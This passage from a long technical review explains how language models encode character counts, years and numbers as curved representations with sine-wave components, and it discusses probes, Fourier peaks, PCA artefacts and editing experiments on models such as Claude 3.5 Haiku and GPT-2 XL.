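| R² on an open line with a wide kernel | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |

If the curve were a closed loop, six components would provide three sine waves and allow an R² of only 0.83. The value of 0.985 is much easier to explain if the curve has two ends. These figures leave out noise, which matters most for weak waves because a probe has to multiply them by large weights, and this also amplifies the noise.

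A probe with a high R² can still make sizeable errors. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of 5.3 characters. The logistic probes have a typical error of 5, so a linear probe reads the curve almost as accurately. But an error of 5 characters is longer than the average token and could lead to a wrong judgment about whether the next word fits on the line.

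Karkada and colleagues tested how a probe's error decays as it is given more principal components of the word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. For each number of components r, they trained the probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on another 60, repeating this 100 times. They report that the training error fell at the predicted rate of about 1/r. At 60 components, the probe could fit every training year exactly, and its error on the test years rose to a sharp peak. Penalizing large weights removed this peak.

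The test shows that adding faster waves improves the probe, but it supports the predicted rate less clearly. The proof gives an upper bound on the error for values on a circle, whereas historical years lie on a line with two ends. If the coordinates were exactly the waves of an open line, the error should fall faster than 1/r. Irregularities in the word vectors may slow that decrease.

An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, in this case the year. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a probe that also learns which function of the year to predict. It first finds the function that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can predict best, with a penalty on functions that bend sharply. It then finds the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

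Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Each input contained only the name of a work and its creator, and Modell held out half of the works for testing. The probe recovered several functions of the release year from the middle layers, some more accurately than the year itself. Linear readouts could also roughly separate the works by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s.

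This is good evidence for a curve, because a weighted sum can't single out a middle decade if the years lie on a straight line. It also comes from individual vectors, so averaging can't have produced the curve. It is weaker evidence that the slowest waves come first, because the penalty favours slow functions.

### Why resolution coarsens at higher counts

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features and probe responses widen at higher counts, an effect called dilation. This is inconsistent with translation symmetry in the plain count, which would make the widths the same at every count. Dilation appears in feature dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed reference point, and they compare the effect with the way animals perceive larger numbers less precisely.

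Relabelling the scale might restore the symmetry, as with the years in GPT-2 small. But a logarithmic scale would give the counts from 1 to 12 as much of the curve as those from 12 to 150. This change in scale seems too strong for widths that Gurnee and colleagues call "slowly dilating". Relabelling also wouldn't explain why the model's scale is stretched.

The main explanations for the ripples don't predict dilation. Word co-occurrence statistics don't include pair counts for positions in a line. The truncated circle and the simulated points both use the same width for every value, so to produce dilation, Gurnee and colleagues would have to manually widen the kernel or the attractive zone at higher counts.

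Truncation could produce dilation if some counts mattered more than others. Every line passes through the low counts, but only wide text reaches the high ones. If training penalizes errors in proportion to how often they occur, the best low-dimensional curve should represent the common counts at finer resolution. But precision matters most near the end of a line, when the model has to determine whether another word fits, which would favour fine resolution around common line widths instead of at the start.

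Accumulated error is another possibility, and it fits the way the model counts. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the heads in the first layer roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. If each token adds an independent error, the typical error grows as the square root of the count, so it is three times as large at 135 characters as at 15. Each mean vector at a high count then averages vectors from a longer section of the curve, which makes it similar to the mean vectors for a wider range of counts. On a square-root scale, half the curve lies below a count of about 44, so low counts are stretched less than on a logarithmic scale.

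The same mechanism could explain why the peaks sharpen in later layers, where the model has corrected some of its errors. A direct test would use text in which every token has the same length, so the model wouldn't have to estimate lengths. If the dilation largely disappeared, most of it would come from accumulated error. If it remained, high counts are probably closer together on the curve itself.

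## Why number representations also have sharp periodic components

When similarity falls gradually with distance, the slow waves are strong and the faster ones get steadily weaker. The vectors for whole numbers also have strong slow waves, but they have a few isolated fast ones too, with periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports these peaks in GPT-2 XL, which has a single token for each whole number up to 520. The researchers put the numbers' input vectors in order, treated each coordinate as a signal along the number line, and measured the strength of each frequency across all coordinates. Several other pretrained models had similar peaks. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like patterns in most of the models it surveys,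 with OLMo 2 32B as the exception. The waves also appear after the input layer. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes built from sine waves were usually over 80% accurate at identifying a number from the inner layers of six models.

Shared digit tokens produce the bands between years in Gemma 2 2B, but they can't explain the peaks in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, "47" and "57" are unrelated tokens, so the model has to learn any resemblance between them.

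### A bonus for matching last digits

We can place 100 integers on a circle and start with a smooth kernel. We then add a bonus b to the similarity of any two numbers that differ by a multiple of 10, including each number with itself. The new kernel still depends only on the gap between two numbers, so its eigenvectors are the same waves as before.

Only the eigenvalues change. The bonus applies at ten gaps (0, 10, 20, …, 90), so it adds

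b × Σ cos(2πmj/10), with j running from 0 to 9,

to the eigenvalue of the wave with m cycles. If m is a multiple of 10, every cosine is 1 and the sum is 10. For any other m, the ten terms cancel. The bonus therefore adds 10b to the waves with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cycles, whose periods are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and nothing to the others. (It also raises the constant wave, which centring removes.)

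The table uses an exponential kernel of width 10, summed over every way around the circle as for the months.

| Period | 100 | 50 | 25 | 11.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, no bonus | 14.36 | 7.77 | 2.75 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Eigenvalue, b = 0.2 | 14.36 | 7.77 | 2.75 | 0.62 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 2.05 |

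A modest bonus makes the period-10 wave about four times as strong as the neighbouring wave of period 11.1. As with the circle of fifths in Bach's chorales, translation symmetry turns the coordinates into waves, but only smoothness puts the slow waves first. Storan and colleagues found the same chord structure inside ChordBERT, a language model for chord sequences.

The example predicts a peak at period 3.33, which is not among the periods Zhou and colleagues name. Other similarity bonuses could make this peak relatively faint. If numbers that differ by a multiple of 5 also resemble each other, periods 5 and 2.5 get stronger. Similarity among even numbers and among odd numbers strengthens period 2, and similarity between numbers with neighbouring last digits strengthens period 10 most. These bonuses strengthen period 3.33 little or not at all.

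The peaks hardly change when numbers lie on an open line instead of a circle. Last digits repeat in the same order along the whole line, so for the integers 0 to 99 the last-digit bonus contributes exactly the same matrix as on the circle. Only the smooth part of the kernel changes at the ends.

### A line and several circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, represents the integers from 0 to 360. After the first layer, the Fourier spectrum of the residual stream had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The similarity between two numbers also rose and fell periodically with the gap between them, as the bonus predicts. The leading principal component was close to a straight line from 0 to 99 but jumped sharply at 100, so the symmetry fails between two-digit and three-digit numbers.

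They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as a combination of a itself and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call the result a generalized helix. It combines circular motions with one straight motion, the form that von Neumann and Schoenberg derived. One of its nine functions, sin(πa), contributes nothing because it is zero for every whole number a.

The line and the period-100 wave stand in for the slow waves of an open scale, the first of which is nearly straight. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so this wave is weaker evidence than the sharp peaks. In their fit, waves with longer periods were stronger, matching the order in the table.

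### Peaks that don't reveal the last digit

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that number representations can have a peak at period 10 even when the model doesn't group numbers by last digit. It reports peaks in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, in the word vectors GloVe and FastText, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text.

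A list of how often each number appears in text has peaks in its spectrum because writers favour round numbers. In an extreme version, every multiple of 10 has the value 1 and every other number has 0. The spectrum of this list has equal peaks at the same five periods as the bonus. But the list only separates multiples of 10 from other numbers, so a classifier using it could identify the last digit at most 20% of the time.

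To test for more than peaks, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes (logistic regression) to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T, which is the last digit when T = 10. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect classification.

They also proved a theorem about the relationship between peaks and probes. Averaging the vectors of all numbers with the same last digit cancels every wave that doesn't repeat every ten steps. The spread of the ten averages therefore depends only on the power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Without any power there, the averages coincide. The best weights for logistic regression are then zero, and the probe can only guess. (A different linear rule could still beat chance if the groups had lopsided shapes.)

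Power at these periods is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose we represent each number from 0 to 999 by a single coordinate, its last digit plus the number formed by the digits before it. Then 347 becomes 34 + 7 = 41, and 410 becomes 41 + 0 = 41. The power at period 10 is 100 times that of neighbouring frequencies. But the coordinate takes only 109 values, and no two numbers with the same last digit share a value, so a classifier that predicts the last digit from this coordinate is right for at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers, barely better than guessing.

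The published proof uses a similar formula but gives the preceding digits more than nine times the weight of the last digit. This also strengthens the other frequencies, so the power at period 10 is never more than 23% above its neighbours. The proof therefore shows only that strong periodic power isn't enough, and the digit-sum example shows that a visible peak isn't enough either.

Readability depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within each group. Fu and colleagues found that the vectors of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than a transformer's. But even along the direction that best separated the groups, the LSTM's ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's, and probes on its vectors did no better than chance.

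### What the network and the text contribute

Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with each number from 0 to 999 represented by a single token. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. AdamW and Muon are optimizers, which use a network's errors to adjust its weights.

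| κ for the last digit | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | about 0 | – |

All of these networks had peaks at 2, 5 and 10. Neither optimizer was always better. The LSTM had 232 million parameters, against about 320 million for the others, but its smaller size probably didn't cause its failure. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

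The researchers then kept the transformer and Muon, and altered what the model could learn from the text.

| Change | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
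| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The words near a number and the other numbers in the text both raise the score. Replacing the numbers with sequences from other texts keeps the patterns among them but breaks their link to the surrounding words, and the score drops by more than half. Blocking interaction between numbers leaves only the link to the words, and the score is 45.0.

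The peaks remain even when numbers are replaced by random draws that preserve only how often each number occurs. The theory of word embeddings can't explain this, because after the replacement every number has the same co-occurrence relative to chance with every word, so the rows of M* for different numbers are identical and centring removes them. A likelier source is the table of token vectors, which these models use for both input and output. To predict common numbers more often than rare ones, the model needs a direction in this table that tracks how often each number occurs, and those rates of occurrence have peaks of their own.

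Peaks can therefore appear just because round numbers are common, even if the similarity between numbers doesn't depend on the distance between them. Being able to read a number's last digit from its representation is much better evidence for the kind of kernel in the worked example.

In the unaltered transformer, κ is 96.1 for odd versus even, 34.9 for remainders after division by 4, and near zero for division by 3, 7 and 9. It is only 63.5 for division by 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for division by 5 has to treat 3 and 8 alike, so it relies mainly on periods 5 and 2.5. The last-digit probe can also use periods 10, 3.33 and 2, and its higher score suggests that these periods carry much of the information.

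### Learning the digits from sums

Fu and colleagues found that transformers can also learn readable digits when trained on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, both optimizers produced sharp peaks, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the probes stayed near chance, and the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights.

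The tokenizer makes the difference. It splits long numbers into chunks of three digits, and each chunk of the answer is

(chunk of a + chunk of b + carry) mod 1000,

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. The model has to learn addition that wraps around, as on a clock with 1,000 hours. Waves whose periods divide 1,000 suit this task, and they include 2, 5 and 10. If every sum is a single token below 1,000, nothing wraps around. In a check with six-digit sums, three-digit chunks produced the peaks and readable remainders, but a tokenizer that made most numbers single tokens did not.

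The periodic components also depend on the number base. After training on sums in base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 were readable. Training in base 16 produced peaks at arbitrary frequencies, and remainders were not readable. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), so a network can solve two smaller problems and combine the answers, but 16 does not. This explanation fits the results, but they cover only three bases. Bases 8 and 9, which also can't be split this way, would test it.

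### How models add with waves

In earlier work on addition, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, which it solved with 99.7% accuracy. They found that the model uses slow waves to locate the answer roughly and fast waves to select the exact number. Fast waves separate consecutive numbers more clearly. The cosine similarity of two consecutive numbers is 0.9999 in the plane of a wave with period 520, but 0.81 with period 10 and −1 with period 2.

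To test these roles, they removed slow or fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and of the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. They treated waves with periods up to about 10 as fast.

| Accuracy after removing | Slow waves | Fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| From attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| From MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
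| From both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The type of error also depended on which waves were removed. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. This is stronger evidence than a spectrum because it shows how the waves affect the answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add using the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers found in small networks trained on wrap-around addition. In each plane, a number is an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the waves for a and b to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build the waves for a + b, and later layers turn them into an answer.

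They tested the helix by activation patching, which means copying a vector from one run of the model into another. Copying the real vector for *a* into a different sum raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the principal components did better than the helix, so the helix isn't a complete description of how the model represents numbers.

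One step of the Clock is still missing. Combining two angles requires products of waves, as in

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes them.

Llama-3.1-8B even uses base 10 for months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model represents the months as a circle at the word "August", but at the position where it works out the answer, a circle appears only several layers after the addition. It represents the sum with waves whose periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12.

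### Models that never do arithmetic

These results suggest two explanations for the periodic components. The statistical explanation is that they reflect how people write numbers, and the functional explanation is that a model learns them because they help it add. Both predict periods of 2, 5 and 10, since numbers in text and three-digit chunks are both decimal. But only the statistical explanation predicts periodic components in a model that never does arithmetic, if the functional one is taken strictly.

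Word vectors give the clearest support for the statistical account, because word2vec never does addition. On the same 10 billion tokens, word2vec had clear peaks and a κ of 29.3 for the last digit, and vectors computed directly from a version of PMI scored 27.1. The transformer whose numbers can't interact also supports this account, since it never has access to both numbers in a sum. It scored 45.0 for the last digit and 85.9 for odd versus even. Both results extend the argument of Karkada and colleagues to a kernel that isn't smooth.

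The functional account does badly in the reverse test, because training on addition produces decimal waves only if the tokenizer requires them. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on addition alone, and it reached 94.4% accuracy without any fast peaks. Like the single-token sums that Fu and colleagues studied, this task never requires the numbers to wrap around.

Pretraining on text can give a model's number representations periodic components before the model learns to add. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained from random weights on the same task. It reached 100% in all five runs when its number vectors came from a pretrained model and stayed fixed while the rest trained from scratch. Fu and colleagues found that their ordinary transformer learned long addition faster than the one trained on random numbers, but the latter had also missed everything else that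 text conveys about numbers.

Statistics alone may not account for all of the structure in a full language model. Letting numbers interact raised the last-digit score from 45.0 to 85.4, but numbers interact in sums as well as in dates, prices and lists. Training on text with only the arithmetic removed would show how much arithmetic contributes. Larger models also have structure that last digits can't explain. In DeepSeek-V3, linear probes can read the remainder after division by 7 (κ = 84.4) and by 9 (κ = 92.0), while probes for both remainders perform at chance in GPT-2. Practice with arithmetic could produce this structure, but so could text about weeks, in which 7, 14 and 21 often occur together.

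## Whether the ripples are artefacts and whether models use them

PCA returns sine waves from almost any set of vectors that changes gradually, even a random one. Waves in a PCA plot are therefore weak evidence that anything in a model oscillates, and they don't show that the model uses the curve. The best evidence that a model does use it comes from experiments that edit the character count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

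### Waves in genetic maps

In the late 1970s, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began using PCA to summarize how human gene frequencies vary across continents. Their maps of each component showed gradients and waves, which geneticists traditionally interpreted as signs of major migrations.

Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that the patterns can appear without any such migration. They simulated populations on a square grid that exchange migrants equally with their neighbours. The first component was a gradient across the grid, the second was a gradient at right angles to the first, and the next two looked like a saddle and a mound.

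Cosine waves on a square explain all four shapes. The two gradients are cos πx and cos πy, the saddle is their product, and the mound is −(cos 2πx + cos 2πy). Unequal migration, irregular habitats and uneven sampling distorted the maps, but gradients and waves usually remained.

The cause is the same as for dates and years, since genetic similarity falls with geographic distance. The blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) adds that populations may still have expanded from particular regions, but PCA maps are a poor way to find out.

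### Waves in random walks

A random walk can produce the same waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. When PCA was run on the walk's positions, the leading coordinates closely followed cosines, and pairs of them traced Lissajous curves.

In so many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the walk is the same as the rough helix described earlier, which takes every step along a new axis, apart from rotation and scale. For a walk of n steps, principal component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n) and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

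| Leading components of a long random walk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 61% | 76% | 83% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, only slightly more than the 91% that six capture for a random walk. Such a high share shows little about a curve beyond its smoothness.

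Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk with a pull towards the origin, in which each step first multiplies the position by 1 − α. The point eventually wanders at a nearly constant distance from the origin. This walk is the first-order Markov process from the discussion of cosine transforms, so the similarities between its positions follow an exponential kernel, like the one Karkada and colleagues fitted to word counts.

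Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn attributes the waves to smoothness and to shifts in time or space. Suppose each of a hundred recordings contains a single bump, at a different time. If the bump is equally likely to occur at any time, the covariance between two moments depends mainly on the gap between them, so PCA returns waves even though nothing in any recording repeats. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

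### What the controls can establish

Asking whether ripples are "real" is too vague because the question combines three claims that need different evidence. In a random walk, for example, positions at nearby steps really are close together, but nothing oscillates.

| Claim | True of a random walk? | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| The similarity structure is real | Yes | Held-out texts, shuffled labels, similarities computed without PCA |
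| Each sine component is a meaningful part | No | Smooth noise with the same kernel, a different range of values |
| The model computes with the curve | Does not apply | Removing or replacing parts of a vector |

One can check the similarity structure of the character count by computing the mean vectors from half of the texts and testing whether the other half gives the same curve in the same directions. Shuffling the counts among tokens before averaging should make the curve disappear. Together these checks rule out sampling noise, but not a property that changes smoothly with the count, such as the line width, because its effect also repeats in new texts and disappears after shuffling.

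Computing similarities directly from the vectors avoids PCA. For a centred random walk, the inner product between two positions keeps falling as they move apart, right to the end of the walk, so it never becomes positive again after turning negative. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, similarities between count vectors become positive again, so smoothness of this kind can't explain the ringing. The test needs the full vectors, because projecting a narrow kernel onto a few components can create ringing.

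Held-out data can't show that the separate waves are meaningful, because a new sample from the same smooth process has the same pattern of similarity and so gives the same waves. Shinn likewise found that ordinary cross-validation doesn't detect phantom oscillations. A more useful test is to generate random vectors with the measured kernel. Any feature that also appears in their components needs no explanation beyond the kernel.

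Another good check is to change the range analysed, because a wave that belongs to the representation would keep its period. The slowest component of a 1,000-step random walk has a period of 2,000 steps, but analysing only the first 500 steps reduces it to 1,000. The sharp waves in number representations should keep their period of 10, which comes from decimal digits. The slow waves for years and character counts should change period, because translation symmetry on an open line makes their frequencies depend on the range. That change would not count against the derivation, which predicts the similarities and needs no built-in frequencies.

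The strengths of the waves can still be informative, because they depend on the measured kernel. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) finds a similar division in systems on a grid, where the grid determines the waves and the sampled configurations determine their eigenvalues.

### Removing and replacing the character count

To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted it. In one early layer, they zeroed the part of each vector that lay along the leading principal components of the mean count vectors. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting the count directions had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break.

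Deleting directions can also damage other features that share them. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is active on so many tokens that other features are less able to share its directions. The small effect on other predictions supports this view.

They then replaced the count in a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The current line had reached 42, and the expected continuation, " aluminum.", needed ten more, so the model should break the line. For each count c they tried, they edited the vector as follows:

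new vector = old vector − mean vector for the original count + mean vector for c.

They made this change in three adjacent early layers. They also edited the token before the last one, giving it a count six lower so the two counts stayed consistent. The edits changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they affected only the six-dimensional count subspace. The same deletion and replacement tests also worked in the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters left.

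Replacement is a stronger test than deletion because it tests a specific prediction about where the line should break. But each edit changes all six coordinates together, so the experiment would give much the same result if the model used only one straight direction within the subspace.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count without editing any vectors. Some attention heads that normally link each line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which separates sections in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only moderate effects, and strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more.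 The experiment supports the proposed role of the heads and avoids unnatural vectors, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

### Rotating one count curve against another

The weights of certain attention heads give better evidence that the model uses the bend. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The inner product of query and key determines how much attention the earlier token receives. In these heads, the query encodes the number of characters so far, i, and the key at a line-break token encodes the width of the line it ended, k.

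Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate one curve against the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. If both curves were flat circles with an angle θ per character, the score would be

cos(θ(k − i − ε)).

The alignment is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. To check this, the researchers passed their probes for character count and line width through the head's query and key matrices and compared the results. The highest similarities were just off the diagonal, as expected if the offset is small.

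A one-dimensional representation can't do this, because the product of two single numbers doesn't peak where they match. Even if the head adds constants, the score is (ai + b)(ck + d), with a, b, c and d fixed, which is still a straight line in i for any given width.

The comparison requires a curved representation, but the curve doesn't have to be made of sine waves. The score −(k − i − ε)² peaks in the same place, and a head can compute it from 1, i and i² in the query and 1, k and k² in the key. A parabola would work too, although its vectors would get longer as the count rises. Rotation keeps the vectors at a constant length, which suits a transformer because it repeatedly rescales them.

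Faster waves would make the peak narrower. On a flat circle of 150 values, the score drops only 2.2% five characters from the peak. With equal waves of one, two and three cycles, it drops 10%, so the head can separate nearby widths more easily. The ringing also produces weaker peaks at wrong widths. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, limits the effect of these extra peaks.

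The model combines boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three, because a single head's output can be similar at two different distances from the end of the line. One head, for example, doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is a two-dimensional curve that distinguishes all the distances.

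The last step of the task relies much less on curvature, because testing which of two values is larger doesn't require a curve the way finding where they match does. The model has to check whether the next word is longer than the space left on the line. Late in the network, it represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate bends. A flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

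### Steering along other concept curves

Bhalla and colleagues edited representations of temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They divided each scale into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the vectors in each bin, and moved along straight segments between neighbouring averages. They kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance. At each point, they recorded the model's next-word probabilities, such as those of "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" after a sentence about the temperature.

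The probabilities changed smoothly along these paths, which shows that the layer-19 vectors affect the answers but is limited evidence that curvature matters. Bhalla and colleagues describe the temperature and age curves as lines. They don't compare their path along the bent curves with a straight one between distant values. If the straight path skipped the intermediate answers or produced unrelated words, there would be stronger evidence that the bend matters.

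The edit is also less precise than the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Bhalla and colleagues describe it, they add the target's offset from the average of the whole curve without first removing the prompt's existing position. They start from a prompt near the middle of the scale, which is close to the average if the scale is a straight line. But on a circle, steering from one day towards the opposite side would leave the vector at the centre, where it represents no particular day.

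### Curves built from separate features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) instead describes each representation vector as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a non-negative activation. A curve can then arise from separate features whose activations are correlated, so it doesn't have to be treated as a special case.

In a simple example, each month of the year has its own feature direction, at right angles to the others. The vector for April has a value of 1 on the April feature, ½ on the March and May features, and zero on the rest. The other months follow the same pattern. The cosine similarity is 0.67 for neighbouring months, 0.17 for months two apart and zero beyond that. Because similarity depends only on how far apart two months are in the yearly cycle, the principal components are sine waves. The months lie on a circle in the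 first two components, and the first six account for 96% of the variance.

A curve in a few dimensions is therefore compatible with both accounts. Peng and colleagues report that small sets of features in their sparse autoencoders reproduce the curves for dates and colours. They studied two text-embedding models, so they have not tested the account on the residual stream of a language model.

Their broader evidence concerns the stability of features. They predict that larger sparse autoencoders will keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, and about 70% of the feature directions in those with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components computed from different texts shared a median of 1% and a maximum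 of 15%, so most principal components of a whole corpus seem to depend on the choice of texts.

Bhalla and colleagues compared different designs of sparse autoencoder and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Peng and colleagues. Feature directions agreed only weakly across designs, but there was strong agreement on how the features together describe positions along a given concept. They also suggest that steering with a single feature often fails because it pushes the vector off the curve. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Peng and colleagues varied size and training text rather than autoencoder design.

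The descriptions do make different predictions about whether feature directions overlap. In the atomic account, overlap between the directions of related features is a sign that the dictionary is too small or uses too few features per input. Peng and colleagues tested this with 22 directions for words beginning with "a". The median cosine between them fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072. But if a model has packed a curve into six dimensions, the directions that cover it must overlap no matter how large the dictionary is.

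Ringing is particularly hard to explain with perpendicular features, because if activations are never negative, every inner product between two uncentred vectors built from them is zero or positive. Gurnee and colleagues found negative similarities between the count features' own directions, and similar ringing in dictionaries of different sizes, which favours a packed curve. Peng and colleagues might reply that all these dictionaries allow too few features per input, as they argue about earlier dictionaries from Anthropic.

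Features cover similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, which fits the atomic account better. A continuous curve could be divided indefinitely, so larger dictionaries might have been expected to split it into more and more features.

The theorem behind the atomic account proves that the features are unique if the inputs include varied examples of every possible combination of them. Character counts don't seem to meet this condition. A token has only one count, so features for counts near 20 and near 120 should not both be active. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the ripples are artefacts. A decisive test would be to train larger dictionaries, with more active features per input, on the residual stream of a model that has a count curve. If the negative similarities disappeared, the atomic account would gain support.

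### Testing the faster waves separately

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B show that models use the information in these curves, and the boundary heads give one reason the curves bend. The experiments do not show whether the faster waves affect behaviour, because the edits change slow and fast waves together, and deleting the leading components always removes the slowest waves. Zhou and colleagues did separate slow and fast waves for addition in GPT-2 XL, but the fast waves there are sharp digit components rather than the weaker harmonics of a smooth curve.

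The weights of the boundary heads could provide a first check of whether the heads use the ripples. If a head shifts the whole curve forward by five characters on a loop of 150 values, it should rotate the waves with one, two and three cycles by 12°, 24° and 36°. On a scale with two ends, the angles should still grow roughly in proportion to frequency. A head that uses only the slow wave would not show this pattern.

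A more direct test would give the model conflicting counts by setting the slow waves to 42 characters and the fast ones to 47. Suppose there are three equally strong waves, of one, two and three cycles, and only the slowest is set to 42. The count that best matches all three is then about 46.6, because the faster waves change more quickly with the count and so affect the match more. The model should therefore break lines as if the count were close to 47 if it uses all three waves, and as if it were 42 if it uses only the slowest.
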